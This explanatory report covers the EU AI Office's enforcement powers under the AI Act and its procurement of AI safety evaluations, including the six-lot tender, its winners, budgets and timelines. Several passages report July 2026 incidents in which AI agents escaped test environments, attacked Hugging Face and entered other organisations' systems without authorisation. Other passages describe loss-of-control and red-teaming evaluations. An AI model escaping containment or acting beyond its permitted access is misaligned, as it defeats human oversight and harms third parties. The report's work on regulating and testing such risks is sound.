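# Research procurement and scientific advice at the EU AI Office

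## What is the EU AI Office, and why does it need outside scientists?

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Those rules are part of the AI Act, a regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission (quoted in European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). In practice, it is a service within DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, and not a separate agency. Its formal decisions are decisions of the Commission.

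Enforcement is only part of the work of the European Commission's *European AI Office*. Judging by their titles, two of its six units ("Regulation and Compliance" and "AI Safety") deal with supervision, while others promote robotics, AI in health and the wider use of AI. However, the Office, rather than any national regulator, has sole authority over general-purpose models.

That task is awkward for a public administration, because officials have to judge whether a company has understood and contained the dangers of a model that the company built and knows far better than they do. The Office had 145 staff in July 2026, 38 of them in the AI safety unit, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). It looks outside for much of the scientific knowledge it lacks, by paying research organisations, appointing individual experts and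 consulting a standing panel of scientists.

### General-purpose models and systemic risk

A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks, and other businesses can build it into their own products. Under the Commission's rough numerical test, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (Commission release in PubAffairs Bruxelles, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, 2025). A floating-point operation is one elementary calculation, such as a multiplication, so the total measures the computing used in training. Every provider (the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market) must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

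Providers of the most capable models have further duties because those models may pose a systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market or the public, and can spread through the many products built on them. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the Commission's list covers cyber offence, loss of control, threats to fundamental rights, harmful manipulation, and incidents that are chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

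Article 51 determines which models fall into this class. A model belongs there if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does once its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models. This threshold is practical because a provider can estimate its computing use before release and officials can check the estimate. But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A provider above the threshold may therefore argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below it whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. In both cases, somebody has to measure the model's abilities. MLex reported in March 2026, from an internal document, that the Commission had moved rules on the designation criteria down its list of priorities, so the computing threshold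 will probably continue to decide most cases.

### The powers, and the evidence each one needs

Under Article 89 the Office may monitor whether providers comply with the Act, and whether those that signed the Code of Practice keep to it. The Code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that providers can use to show that they meet their duties. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it and Meta has not. Downstream providers, the businesses that build a general-purpose model into their own systems, may also complain to the Commission, which opened a *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) two days before its enforcement powers began. A complaint about a missing document is easy to verify, but a complaint that a provider has failed to mitigate a systemic risk is much harder, because the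 reader needs to know what adequate mitigation would look like.

Article 91 allows the Commission to demand documents and information. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the material wanted, a deadline and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. The value of the answers depends heavily on the questions, and an official who does not know which test conditions change a result is unlikely to ask for them.

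If the information is insufficient, the Commission may evaluate the model under Article 92 to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. The provider must give access through an API (a software interface for sending inputs to the model) or by other technical means. An implementing regulation that entered into force on 10 August 2026 sets out the procedure (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

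Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a provider to comply with its duties, to mitigate a risk or, at the extreme, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may ask for mitigation only if a technical evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level", so it cannot lawfully use that part of the power without a credible test. On 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier publicly mentioned recall in reply to a question about incidents with OpenAI's agents. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), it is new for the Commission to raise recall in connection with actual events.

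Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Court of Justice of the EU can review these fines in full, as A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI 14* points out, so the Commission's technical findings may have to withstand scrutiny by judges and the provider's own experts.

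Legal analysis alone cannot establish whether a provider has assessed a model's risks adequately. Suppose that a provider must assess whether its model could help someone break into computer networks. It has the model attempt a difficult hacking exercise 100 times, records two successes and concludes that the risk is low. A lawyer can establish that the test took place, that the provider documented it and that it concerned a risk the Act covers. But if the tries are independent, a 2 percent success rate gives an attacker who tries fifty times a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The rate may also understate what the model can do if the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, or if it refused requests that a determined user could have reworded.

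Someone has to run the model again under stronger conditions, because reading the report more closely will not resolve any of these doubts. Someone also has to decide in advance which result would be worrying, which requires a risk model, a step-by-step account of how the AI model could lead to harm.

A company's description of its test environment, however careful, cannot prove that the environment will contain the models tested in it. In July 2026, an autonomous agent running on two OpenAI models left its closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered the systems of three organisations without authorisation during tests.

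### From duties to enforcement

Providers have had legal duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

In the year before its powers applied, the Office depended on providers' goodwill, which was uneven. An official said in March 2026 that some smaller providers had been forthcoming, while larger ones hesitated to share information, even the mandatory summary of training data (Bertuzzi, 2026). Access to models had to be negotiated. TVN24's *Giganci AI w dialogu z UE* reported that OpenAI was at one point offering the Commission access to a new model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not yet reached that subject. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that requests for information and, where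 necessary, access to models would become mandatory from August 2026 (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

The Commission used the first of these powers within the month, though sources disagree on the exact day. The commentary on Mondaq gives 29 August 2026, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and Mondaq's *AI Round-Up August 2026* (2026) both give 24 August. The earlier date is much more likely, because the press was already reporting the requests on 26 August. Virkkunen posted about the Commission's action on LinkedIn on the weekend of Saturday 29 August, which may explain the confusion.

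In its requests on safety and security, the Commission asked developers how they protect their models against theft by people or by AI, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Virkkunen described these questions to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, 2026) and confirmed that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests. The Commission's requests on copyright and transparency went to developers that had not published the training-data summary or had not answered informal questions.

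Accounts differ on how many companies received which set of requests. Euractiv and the Mondaq commentary apply the figure of more than 30 only to the copyright requests. Regnier, speaking for the Commission, gave it as the total for both sets, "more than 30 AI companies in two main areas" in translation, as quoted in TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. Both versions could be true if nearly all the companies received copyright requests and a smaller group, many of them the same companies, received safety requests. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers before the Office, supports that reading. He says that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions under Article 55. The Commission has not named the recipients. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, places them in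 the United States, Europe and Asia.

These letters were a mild first step. They were titled "Simple request for information", Mätzler notes, and Euractiv reports that a company that ignores one can expect a second request before it risks a fine. The two sets of letters require very different work from the Office. Checking whether a company has published a summary is clerical, at least at first. Deciding whether a company gives outside evaluators enough access requires knowing what a competent evaluation needs, and that knowledge has to come from people who have carried one out.

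### Three channels, and two bodies that differ from them

etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission has begun to build its own secure test environments. The Commission also brings in outside expertise through three channels. Contractors are organisations it pays to deliver services to the Office. Its AI safety tender, for example, includes a lot (a separately awarded part of the call) for evaluating the safety and security of AI agents. Appointed experts are independent specialists the Commission may name under Article 92 to evaluate a model on its behalf. The scientific panel is a standing group of 60 independent experts under Article 68 that advises the Office and national authorities. It can also send the Office a qualified alert, which is a reasoned formal warning about a model.

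Two other advisory bodies have similar-sounding roles. The AI Board represents the governments of the Member States. It coordinates national authorities, helps them share regulatory experience and advises on policy. The Advisory Forum represents industry, start-ups, academia and civil society. Its permanent members include the Agency for Fundamental Rights, the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA and the standardisation organisations.

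The Commission announced the panel and the Forum together on 1 June in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Members of both serve two-year terms. Both bodies offer technical advice, but only the panel can issue a qualified alert. The Forum deals with a broad range of issues across the Act, including standards and implementation problems. The panel concentrates on general-purpose models. It advises on which of them to classify as posing systemic risk, how to evaluate them, and what to do about risks that cross national markets.

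## What has the AI Office bought, and what does its AI safety tender ask for?

The AI Office's main purchase of scientific help is a call for tenders (a public invitation to bid for contracts) worth about €9 million, titled "Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety" (EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032). Through it, the Commission hired research organisations and consultancies to work out how general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm, build tests for those harms and do some of the testing on request. The Commission has also sought outside help with explaining and writing rules, including a chatbot on the AI Act for small firms and support in preparing the Code of Practice.

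### Timetable, money and conditions

The Commission announced the tender in spring 2025, before bidding opened, so that interested organisations could sign up for details. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* then put the budget at €9,080,000. A Romanian listing of public contracts, licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), dates the call itself to 10 July 2025 and gives an estimated value of €9,330,000, so the Commission may have added €250,000 in between. Bids were due on 25 August at 16:00 (Werner, 2025, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*). Organisations that had missed the spring announcement therefore had six and a half weeks, during the summer holidays, to find partners and write a technical proposal.

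The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, which mainly pays for deploying digital technology. A separate EU programme, Horizon Europe, largely handles research. The European Commission's *Digital Europe Work Programme 2025–2027* (2026) places enforcement of "the world's first comprehensive AI law" under the same objective as the spread of generative AI and its use in health care. The tender is worth about a third of the €28 million that the programme set aside for purchases under its AI objective in 2025. It is small compared with the €272 million for European Digital Innovation Hubs, which help firms and public bodies adopt digital technology.

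The European Commission's official notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, classifies the purchase as evaluation consultancy services. The EU's procurement catalogue has separate codes for research and development. A contractor can still do original research under the consultancy code, and several of the tasks need some. But the Commission's stated purpose was narrower. wired-gov's *Dispatch from Brussels* (2025) summarised it as strengthening the Office's capacity to evaluate models and monitor compliance.

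Companies, universities and non-profit organisations could bid, alone or with partners, and could choose a single lot. By default, Digital Europe money is for organisations in the EU and in countries associated with the programme, such as Norway, Ukraine and Türkiye, though the Commission can set other terms in a particular tender. The United Kingdom and the United States are not associated countries, but organisations from both are involved. Experts from the University of Oxford are working on the sociotechnical lot, according to Technopolis Group, the consultancy selected for it. The American non-profit SecureBio (2026) is writing biological tests as a member of the consortium that won Lot 1. The Commission can restrict some of the programme's AI topics to keep out organisations under foreign control, but the involvement of these partners suggests that it did not apply the strictest version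 of that rule here. Every bidder under the programme must assess the security issues in its proposal, and the Commission may make further checks during the work.

The letters "OP" in the reference number stand for open procedure, in which any eligible organisation may submit a full bid without first being shortlisted. The same directorate-general used this procedure for its chatbot tender. Under that tender's specifications, officials follow the usual order of applying exclusion criteria, then selection criteria on whether the bidder can do the work, and then comparing the remaining bids. Neither Werner nor wired-gov reports how the Commission weighed price against quality in the safety tender. The weighting could matter in a field with few specialists, because a heavy emphasis on price favours firms practised at bidding over firms practised at testing models.

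The best evidence on contract length comes from the sociotechnical lot. Technopolis Group first met with the Commission in January 2026, seven months before the Commission could enforce the rules, and expects to work until the end of 2028, almost three years later.

According to the notice, the new tests are to be "private to the Commission", which presumably bars a contractor from publishing them or selling them to a provider. The Commission's service contracts usually give the EU ownership of whatever the contractor creates under them. The contractor keeps the rights to tools and data it already had, and licenses them to the EU where the results depend on them. On those terms, a contractor would keep its general testing software but not the questions it wrote for the Office. Under the Digital Europe rules, access to results is also "intended for eligible country entities", so an American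 or British partner could help write a test and have no assured right to use it afterwards.

### The six lots

Five of the six lots each cover one type of systemic risk, and the sixth covers equipment and methods that the others can share. The amounts below come from a breakdown that circulated among prospective bidders in summer 2025. They add up to the €9.08 million announced in spring, which is some evidence that they are right, but they don't account for the extra €250,000 in the July listing.

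| Lot | Subject | Budget (€ million) | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 1.80 | Help with making or using such weapons |
| 2 | Cyber offence | 2.00 | Finding security holes, writing attack tools, attacking at scale |
| 3 | Loss of control | 1.80 | Models that deceive people, or act so independently that people cannot correct them |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | 1.20 | Persuasive conversations or deceptive advice that lead people into harm |
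| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | 1.20 | Discrimination, and damage to free speech, health or democratic processes |
| 6 | Agentic evaluation interface | 1.08 | Software, cloud support and methods for testing models that act on their own |

More than 60 percent of the money goes to the first three lots, where a single event could be catastrophic. The sociotechnical lot covers the widest subject, but its €1.2 million budget is tied with the manipulation lot's as the smallest among the risk lots. A team working on cyber offence can at least agree on what a successful break-in looks like, but a team measuring damage to democratic processes must first decide what to count, which could use up much of its budget before it tests any model.

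Dividing the work this way helps because no single organisation is likely to understand both pathogens and discrimination in hiring. But the Office must then manage several contractors, who may write tests, set thresholds and report results quite differently. The Commission addresses this with a list of tasks that the first five lots share.

### What the contractors have to deliver

The work starts with workshops in which contractors and AI Office staff together produce a risk model, risk scenarios and thresholds. A scenario specifies the circumstances in which the harm in a risk model occurs, such as who is acting, with what skills and with how much money. A threshold is the test result at which the Office should start to worry. In the notice, the Commission asks for these first because they are to inform the tests. A team that starts with its existing tests will tend to measure whatever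 is easy to measure. Officials who took part in the workshops can also defend a threshold better in court.

The contractors then develop new tests that only the Commission holds. Secrecy helps keep the scores accurate, because questions and answers on the web can end up in the training data of the next model, which may then score well from memory. A provider that knows the test can also prepare its model for it. But outside scientists cannot look for mistakes in a private test, so its quality depends on the contractor and a small number of officials.

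Alongside these, the contractors use existing public tests. These are cheap, other researchers have had the chance to find their faults, and new results can be compared with published ones. Most of the effort goes into deciding which step of the risk model a test measures and what score would be worrying. A multiple-choice biology exam, for instance, measures knowledge, but the step that matters may be whether a novice can follow instructions in a laboratory.

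The contractors must also write a reference procedure and a reporting template for assessing risk with these tests. Such a procedure has to specify details such as the model version, the number of attempts, the tools the model can use and the scoring method. Without it, two competent testers could reach different conclusions about the same model because they tested it differently.

Some evaluations are too expensive to run on every model, and the Commission can order them when it needs them. One is red-teaming, in which specialists try to get around a model's safeguards. Another is an uplift study, which measures how much a model helps by comparing people who attempt a task with it to people who attempt it without it. An uplift study gives more direct evidence of danger than a test score, because it measures what people can do with the model. However, it requires recruits, supervision and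 often months of work, so it is poorly suited to decisions the Office has to make quickly.

Finally, the contractors regularly brief the Office on new models, sources of risk, incidents, safeguards, and elicitation techniques, which are ways of drawing out everything a model can do. The briefings supplement the Office's own monitoring and help keep the tests useful, since a threshold that suits the models of early 2026 may be far too low or too high by the end of 2028.

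The scope of these tasks varies by lot. Technopolis Group's description of its own lot closely matches the list but adds a "technical compliance toolkit". The same research can evidently produce both a better understanding of a risk and a checklist for inspectors, but three years and €1.2 million may not be enough to do both well.

### From risk model to report: a worked example

Suppose many railway companies have built the same general-purpose model into their help pages, and the Office suspects that it gives worse advice on refunds to passengers who write in less widely spoken languages. This example has far lower stakes than the real lots, but the steps are the same.

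In the workshop, the team writes down the steps that would lead to harm: passengers rely on the help page, the model makes more mistakes in some languages than in others, a passenger doesn't check the answer, and she misses the deadline and loses her refund. Testing the model can measure only the second step. Evidence for the others has to come from surveys or complaint records. If nearly everyone checks the answer with the railway, the harm is slight even if the model is poor.

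The team then fixes a scenario in which a passenger whose train arrived two hours late asks in Latvian, in a single message, whether she can claim and by when. The team also agrees, before anyone has seen a result, that a gap of more than five percentage points between the error rates in Latvian and in English will count as worrying.

The contractor writes 400 questions, has lawyers and native speakers check the answers, and keeps the set private. The model is asked the same questions in both languages and gets 24 wrong (6 percent) in English and 52 wrong (13 percent) in Latvian. The seven-point gap is above the five-point threshold, but chance could account for part of it. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval (the range of gaps reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about 3 to 11 points. Because that range includes gaps below five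 points, the test doesn't establish that the true gap exceeds the threshold. With 2,000 questions and the same error rates, the interval would narrow to between 5.2 and 8.8 points, all above the threshold.

The contractor fills in the reporting template with the model version, the date, the settings, both error rates, the range and the threshold, and lists the steps that nobody has tested. An official can then see that the model has crossed the threshold, and that harm to passengers is still an assumption. To test this assumption, the Office could order an uplift study in which one group of Latvian speakers claims refunds with the help page and another without it. If the first group still recovers more money, the model works less well for Latvian speakers than for English speakers but leaves them better off than they would be without it. Testing can't settle whether that is acceptable, which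 is a question of law and policy.

### Lot 6, the shared equipment

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by opening web pages, running programs or editing files. Testing one is much harder than asking a model 400 questions, which takes little more than a script, because the agent needs something to act on. The software has to start a fresh, isolated computer, connect the model to it, provide the task and tools, and record every action. It must stop the run at a set time or cost limit, check what the agent has achieved, and repeat the process often enough to give a reliable success rate.

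For this, the Lot 6 contractor supplies an interface for evaluating agents, the necessary software, cloud infrastructure support, and a method for testing models on many benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring). The other contractors can then concentrate on the content of the evaluations. The cyber team could build a practice network for an agent to attack, and the loss-of-control team could check whether an agent stays within the permissions it was given. In the railway example, the sociotechnical team could have the agent fill in the claim form itself and check whether it does so equally well in both languages.

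With a single interface, a difference between two models' results is less likely to come from the tools that different contractors gave them. The Office could also rerun an old test on a new model without the original contractor, provided that its own staff learn to operate the system. But a fault in the shared software would affect all five risk lots at once, and a delay in Lot 6 would leave the other teams to improvise. After the attack on Hugging Face, the Office also has to take the isolation of its own test computers seriously.

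### Help for companies: the service desk and the chatbot

Other purchases serve the companies that must follow the AI Act. In April 2025 the Commission invited bids for an AI Act Service Desk (BABL AI, *European Commission Launches Tender to Establish AI Act Service Desk*, 2025). The desk's outside team was to work with an online information platform, where firms can check whether the law applies to them and send questions to the AI Office. Bids were due on 19 May, three months before those for the safety tender.

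A later call, EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0095, covers two chatbots, one for the AI Act and one for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The cover of the specifications, the European Commission's *Design, Development and Deployment of Public-Facing Multilingual Chatbots*, lists a unit responsible for online platforms, so a neighbouring part of DG CNECT ran this purchase for both laws. The AI Act chatbot is for small and medium-sized firms, start-ups and others without much legal or technical help. It should explain, for example, whether a product counts as high-risk and which duties follow.

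The contractor may feed the chatbots only official, verifiable EU sources, such as the legal texts and the Commission's guidance. It must tell users that they are dealing with an AI system and include terms that limit the Commission's liability. The Digital Services Act chatbot is also strictly barred from judging whether a particular platform has broken the law. The contractor must build that refusal into the design of the conversation and the technical filters, and document how it tested them.

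Building this chatbot requires no new research on AI risk. The hard part is giving correct, readable answers in many languages from existing texts. The chatbot is therefore compliance support, which is useful to small firms that cannot afford a lawyer. The specifications mention possible reuse in policy areas beyond the two laws, but this would be reuse of software for answering questions about rules.

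### Contracted support for the Code of Practice

The Commission also paid for help with the Code of Practice. Technopolis Group says it supported the AI Office in preparing the Code and presents its sociotechnical contract as building on that work. Thirteen appointed experts led the drafting, and about 1,000 people took part in plenary sessions and workshops, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter. With so many participants, even how meetings are arranged and comments are summarised can affect which arguments the drafters notice.

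The criticism reported in the newsletter concerned the role of technology companies. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, alleged that large technology companies had privileged access to the drafting and used it to weaken the Code. They found that nearly half of the organisations invited to special workshops for model providers were American companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some 350 organisations from civil society, academia and European business had more limited opportunities to take part and learned little of what was said in those workshops. Google, however, had complained that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered the model developers. The Commission maintained that all participants had equal opportunities to contribute.

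Contractors' own commercial ties are a separate concern. Consultancies often work for both technology companies and governments, and a firm that helps to prepare a set of rules may later sell advice on how to follow them. For the chatbot tender, DG CNECT required bidders to sign a declaration that they had no conflict of interest and no conflicting professional interest. Unless somebody checks the declaration, its reliability depends on the bidder's account of its clients.

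Technopolis Group helped to prepare the Code, which providers use to show that they comply, and is now developing tests that might reveal non-compliance. Its familiarity with the Code should help it write tests that fit the duties in it, but the firm may be slower than a newcomer to notice risks that the Code leaves out.

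## Who won the safety contracts, and is the money enough?

Only two of the six lots in the AI safety tender have a publicly known lead contractor. FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (Lot 1), and Technopolis Group leads the work on sociotechnical risks (Lot 5). The budgets of these two lots total €3.0 million, a third of the €9.08 million first announced for all six. A search of public announcements up to early October 2026 found no lead contractor for the other four lots, which were budgeted at €6.08 million and include the largest lot, on cyber offence.

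| Lot | Lead contractor | Others named | Award news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | FAR.AI | SecureBio, SaferAI; subcontractors GovAI, Nemesys Insights, Equistamp | 2 February 2026 |
| 2. Cyber offence | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| 3. Loss of control | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | Not found | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor | 2 February 2026, for FAR.AI's part |
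| 5. Sociotechnical risks | Technopolis Group | TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult, Spark; academics from Leiden and Oxford | 6 February 2026 |
| 6. Agentic evaluation interface | Not found | Not found | Not found |

The winners are known from their own announcements. FAR.AI announced its award in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), SecureBio followed a day later, and Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* appeared on 6 February. None of the three published a price, so the only figures available are the budgets, and the winning bids may have been lower.

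EU rules normally require the Commission to publish an award notice in Tenders Electronic Daily, the EU's online journal of public contracts, soon after it signs a contract. The search found no notice for this tender, though one may exist. It would settle several open points. For a framework agreement worth up to €16.7 million at the EU's staff selection office, for instance, the Commission published the winners' names and ranking, the share of the work that one of them would subcontract (10 percent), and the dates on which officials chose that winner and signed the contract, two weeks apart in June 2025.

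Award notices usually also give the number of bids, which would help in judging the prices. A winning price is better evidence of what the work costs when five teams competed for the lot, because a single bidder can ask for nearly the whole budget.

Teams may be working on cyber offence or loss of control despite the gaps in the table. Contractors have no general duty to issue a press release, and a team that writes hacking tests for a regulator has some reason to be discreet. But the Commission can also decline to award a lot if no bid is good enough. Lot 4, at least, clearly has a consortium, because FAR.AI says it will do red-teaming there as a subcontractor.

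### What the Lot 1 team has undertaken to do

FAR.AI brings safety research and red-teaming to Lot 1. Its two partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on risk modelling and governance. Among the subcontractors, GovAI, a British research centre, contributes threat modelling, Nemesys Insights provides knowledge of the weapons themselves, and Equistamp does the engineering for the evaluations. SecureBio lists all of these organisations as consortium members, but their legal responsibilities differ. Partners in a joint bid normally answer together to the Commission for the whole contract, while subcontractors answer to whoever hired them.

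The team's expertise looks uneven across the four kinds of weapon. SecureBio specialises in biology, and Nemesys Insights is the only organisation that FAR.AI credits with expertise in chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. Unless the announcement omits specialists at other members, the team relies heavily on one subcontractor for three of the four subjects.

Over three years, the consortium is to carry out most of the tasks that the Commission listed for the five risk lots. For the biological part, SecureBio says it will supply tests it already has, including its Virology Capabilities Test, write new ones for threat scenarios that existing tests miss, and build the infrastructure to evaluate each new model consistently.

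SecureBio's tasks also include human baselining, which means giving the test a model takes to people with known skills. A model's score of 40 percent on a set of difficult virology questions would be worrying if practising virologists averaged 25 percent, but much less so if they averaged 80 percent. Without human scores, officials would have little basis for setting a threshold, and a company could dispute almost any number they picked.

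The Commission asked for new tests that would be private to it. FAR.AI's description doesn't mention these and refers instead to synthesising available evaluation work, but SecureBio promises custom evaluations. The consortium may plan to write most of its new tests in biology and use existing material for the other three subjects, which would be a sensible way to spend a small budget.

### Non-profits, consultancies and partners from outside the EU

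Before bidding closed, some people in the AI safety field worried that large consultancies would win by default. Those firms are used to the paperwork, whereas a research group with a dozen staff may never have written a public bid. The usual advice was that groups of fewer than 15 people needed a partner and that every bidder needed at least one substantial earlier project.

Lot 1, by contrast, went to FAR.AI, founded only in 2022, and two partners that are also specialist non-profits. One of them, SecureBio, had already won a contract for similar evaluations from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models. That experience lowers the risk for the Commission, and similar tests in the EU and the US would make results easier to compare. But a gap in SecureBio's understanding of biological threats could then affect both sets of tests.

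Lot 5 looks more like a traditional Commission policy study. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, works with two other advisory firms, WIK-Consult and Spark, as well as with TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research, and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that studies how algorithms affect people. The mix suits the subject, since assessing harm to free speech or equal treatment requires lawyers and social scientists as much as programmers. The public announcements do not show whether anyone on the team has tested a leading general-purpose model at scale.

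Of the three Lot 1 partners, only SaferAI is from the EU, while FAR.AI and SecureBio are American. The Commission evidently put experience with these tests ahead of location, which is defensible when so few teams have that experience. But much of what the American partners' staff learn from the contract will stay in the United States. An award notice would at least show which legal entity signed for FAR.AI.

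### What €1.8 million buys

Lot 1's €1.8 million comes to €600,000 a year if spread evenly over three years, or €100,000 a year for each of the six organisations if they share it equally. The actual division is not public, and the lead partner probably receives more than a subcontractor.

If a specialist costs an employer €150,000 a year, including salary, social contributions, equipment and a share of the rent, the annual budget pays for four full-time people, or two-thirds of a full-time post at each organisation. It would pay for six people at €100,000 each, and for between two and three at €250,000, which is a plausible cost for people whom AI companies also want to hire.

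| | Lot 1 | Lot 5 | All six lots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | €1.8 million | €1.2 million | €9.08 million |
| Per year, over three years | €600,000 | €400,000 | €3.03 million |
| Full-time specialists at €150,000 each | 4 | 2.7 | 20 |

Lot 5's budget is spread even more thinly, across at least seven named institutions, which leaves about €57,000 a year for each. Some may contribute only a few days of a professor's time. That works for academic advice but is poorly suited to building and maintaining tests, because someone has to check the answers, repair the software and rerun everything whenever a new model appears.

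Together, the six lots could add the equivalent of about 20 specialists to an AI safety unit that had 38 staff in July 2026. That is a large addition, but the whole operation would still be small, with about 58 people to cover every systemic risk and every provider of the most capable models.

The Lot 1 budget is too small for an uplift study of every major model. If the team recruited 60 people for a study and paid each of them €200 a day for five days, the participants would cost €60,000. Two specialists spending three months designing the study, supervising it and analysing the results would cost another €75,000. The total, excluding laboratory space, would be €135,000, which is less than a quarter of the consortium's annual budget. If four companies each released two major models a year, studying every model would cost €1.08 million, almost twice that budget.

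The contract therefore looks large enough to fund a risk model, thresholds, the adaptation of existing tests and some new tests. It cannot pay for thorough testing of every important release. The Commission is also getting more for its €1.8 million than it would if the work had started from scratch, because SecureBio developed its virology test before the contract began.

### Fifteen months of procurement

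The first award news came on 2 February 2026, 161 days after the deadline for bids and six months before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The period from the announcement in April 2025 to enforcement lasted a little over fifteen months. The contractors had only the last part of it, after signing, to produce something an inspector could use.

Some of the delay was probably unavoidable. Officials have to evaluate bids on six subjects, check for exclusion grounds and conflicts of interest, and give losing bidders time to object before signing. Some contractors also started work before announcing it. Technopolis Group, for example, held its first meeting with the Commission in January. But the AI Act had entered into force in August 2024, eight months before the first announcement, with enforcement already scheduled for August 2026. If the Commission had opened bidding in January 2025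 instead of July, the same procedure would have left its contractors about a year before enforcement.

Developers released several generations of models in the meantime. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, while bidders were still writing their proposals. Anthropic released three versions of Claude Opus, its largest model at the time, between May and November 2025, before any contractor had announced an award. By mid-2026 a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, could break into computer networks autonomously, according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). A team bidding for the cyber lot in August 2025 had to propose a method without having seen a model with comparable abilities.

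Some of the work in the contracts will go out of date faster than the rest. The steps for making a biological weapon change slowly, so a good risk model may last the full three years. A test can become useless within months if every new model answers nearly all the questions correctly. A threshold based on what human experts can do will stay useful longer than a fixed score, which is another reason to pay for human baselines.

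One advantage of the long contracts is that, once a team is in place, the Commission can order another evaluation without repeating a procedure that took nine months from announcement to news of the awards. This applies only to risks that the six lots cover. The incidents of July 2026, when models got out of their test environments, fit best under Lot 3, so the missing name of that lot's winner is the most troubling gap in the public record.

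### When donors help to pay for a regulator's tests

Some of the work for the August 2026 deadline had private funding. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations from entrepreneurs, gave $500,000 to FAR.AI's Integrity Team for manipulation evaluations. The charity describes these as work for the AI Office's manipulation consortium, which is presumably the Lot 4 team. It gave another $200,000 to Apart Research for a six-month task force producing similar evaluations for the Office.

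These two grants make up 60 percent of the $1.16 million that Founders Pledge reports across five grants on AI in the first half of 2026. At about $1.15 to the euro, they are worth some €600,000, or half of Lot 4's three-year budget. FAR.AI's grant alone may well exceed its fee as a subcontractor. If FAR.AI received a quarter of the lot's budget, for instance, it would get €300,000 from the Commission, compared with about €435,000 from the donors.

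In February, FAR.AI had described its part in Lot 4 as red-teaming. The grant is for developing evaluations, so it may cover work outside the subcontract, in which case the Office gets something extra. Or the fee may not cover the cost of the subcontracted work, and donors may be paying for part of what the Commission bought. Founders Pledge does not say which. It is also unclear whether Apart Research has a contract with the Commission or is offering its results for free.

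Founders Pledge explains the grants by saying that the Office has a mandate to enforce standards on manipulation but lacks the capacity to do so. It says the American and British institutes also need outside expertise to fulfil their basic mandates. Founders Pledge was asking for donations, so it had an interest in describing the need as urgent, and it wrote this before the Office's powers took effect. However, the arithmetic above supports its claim, at least for manipulation, since a budget of €400,000 a year pays for fewer than three specialists.

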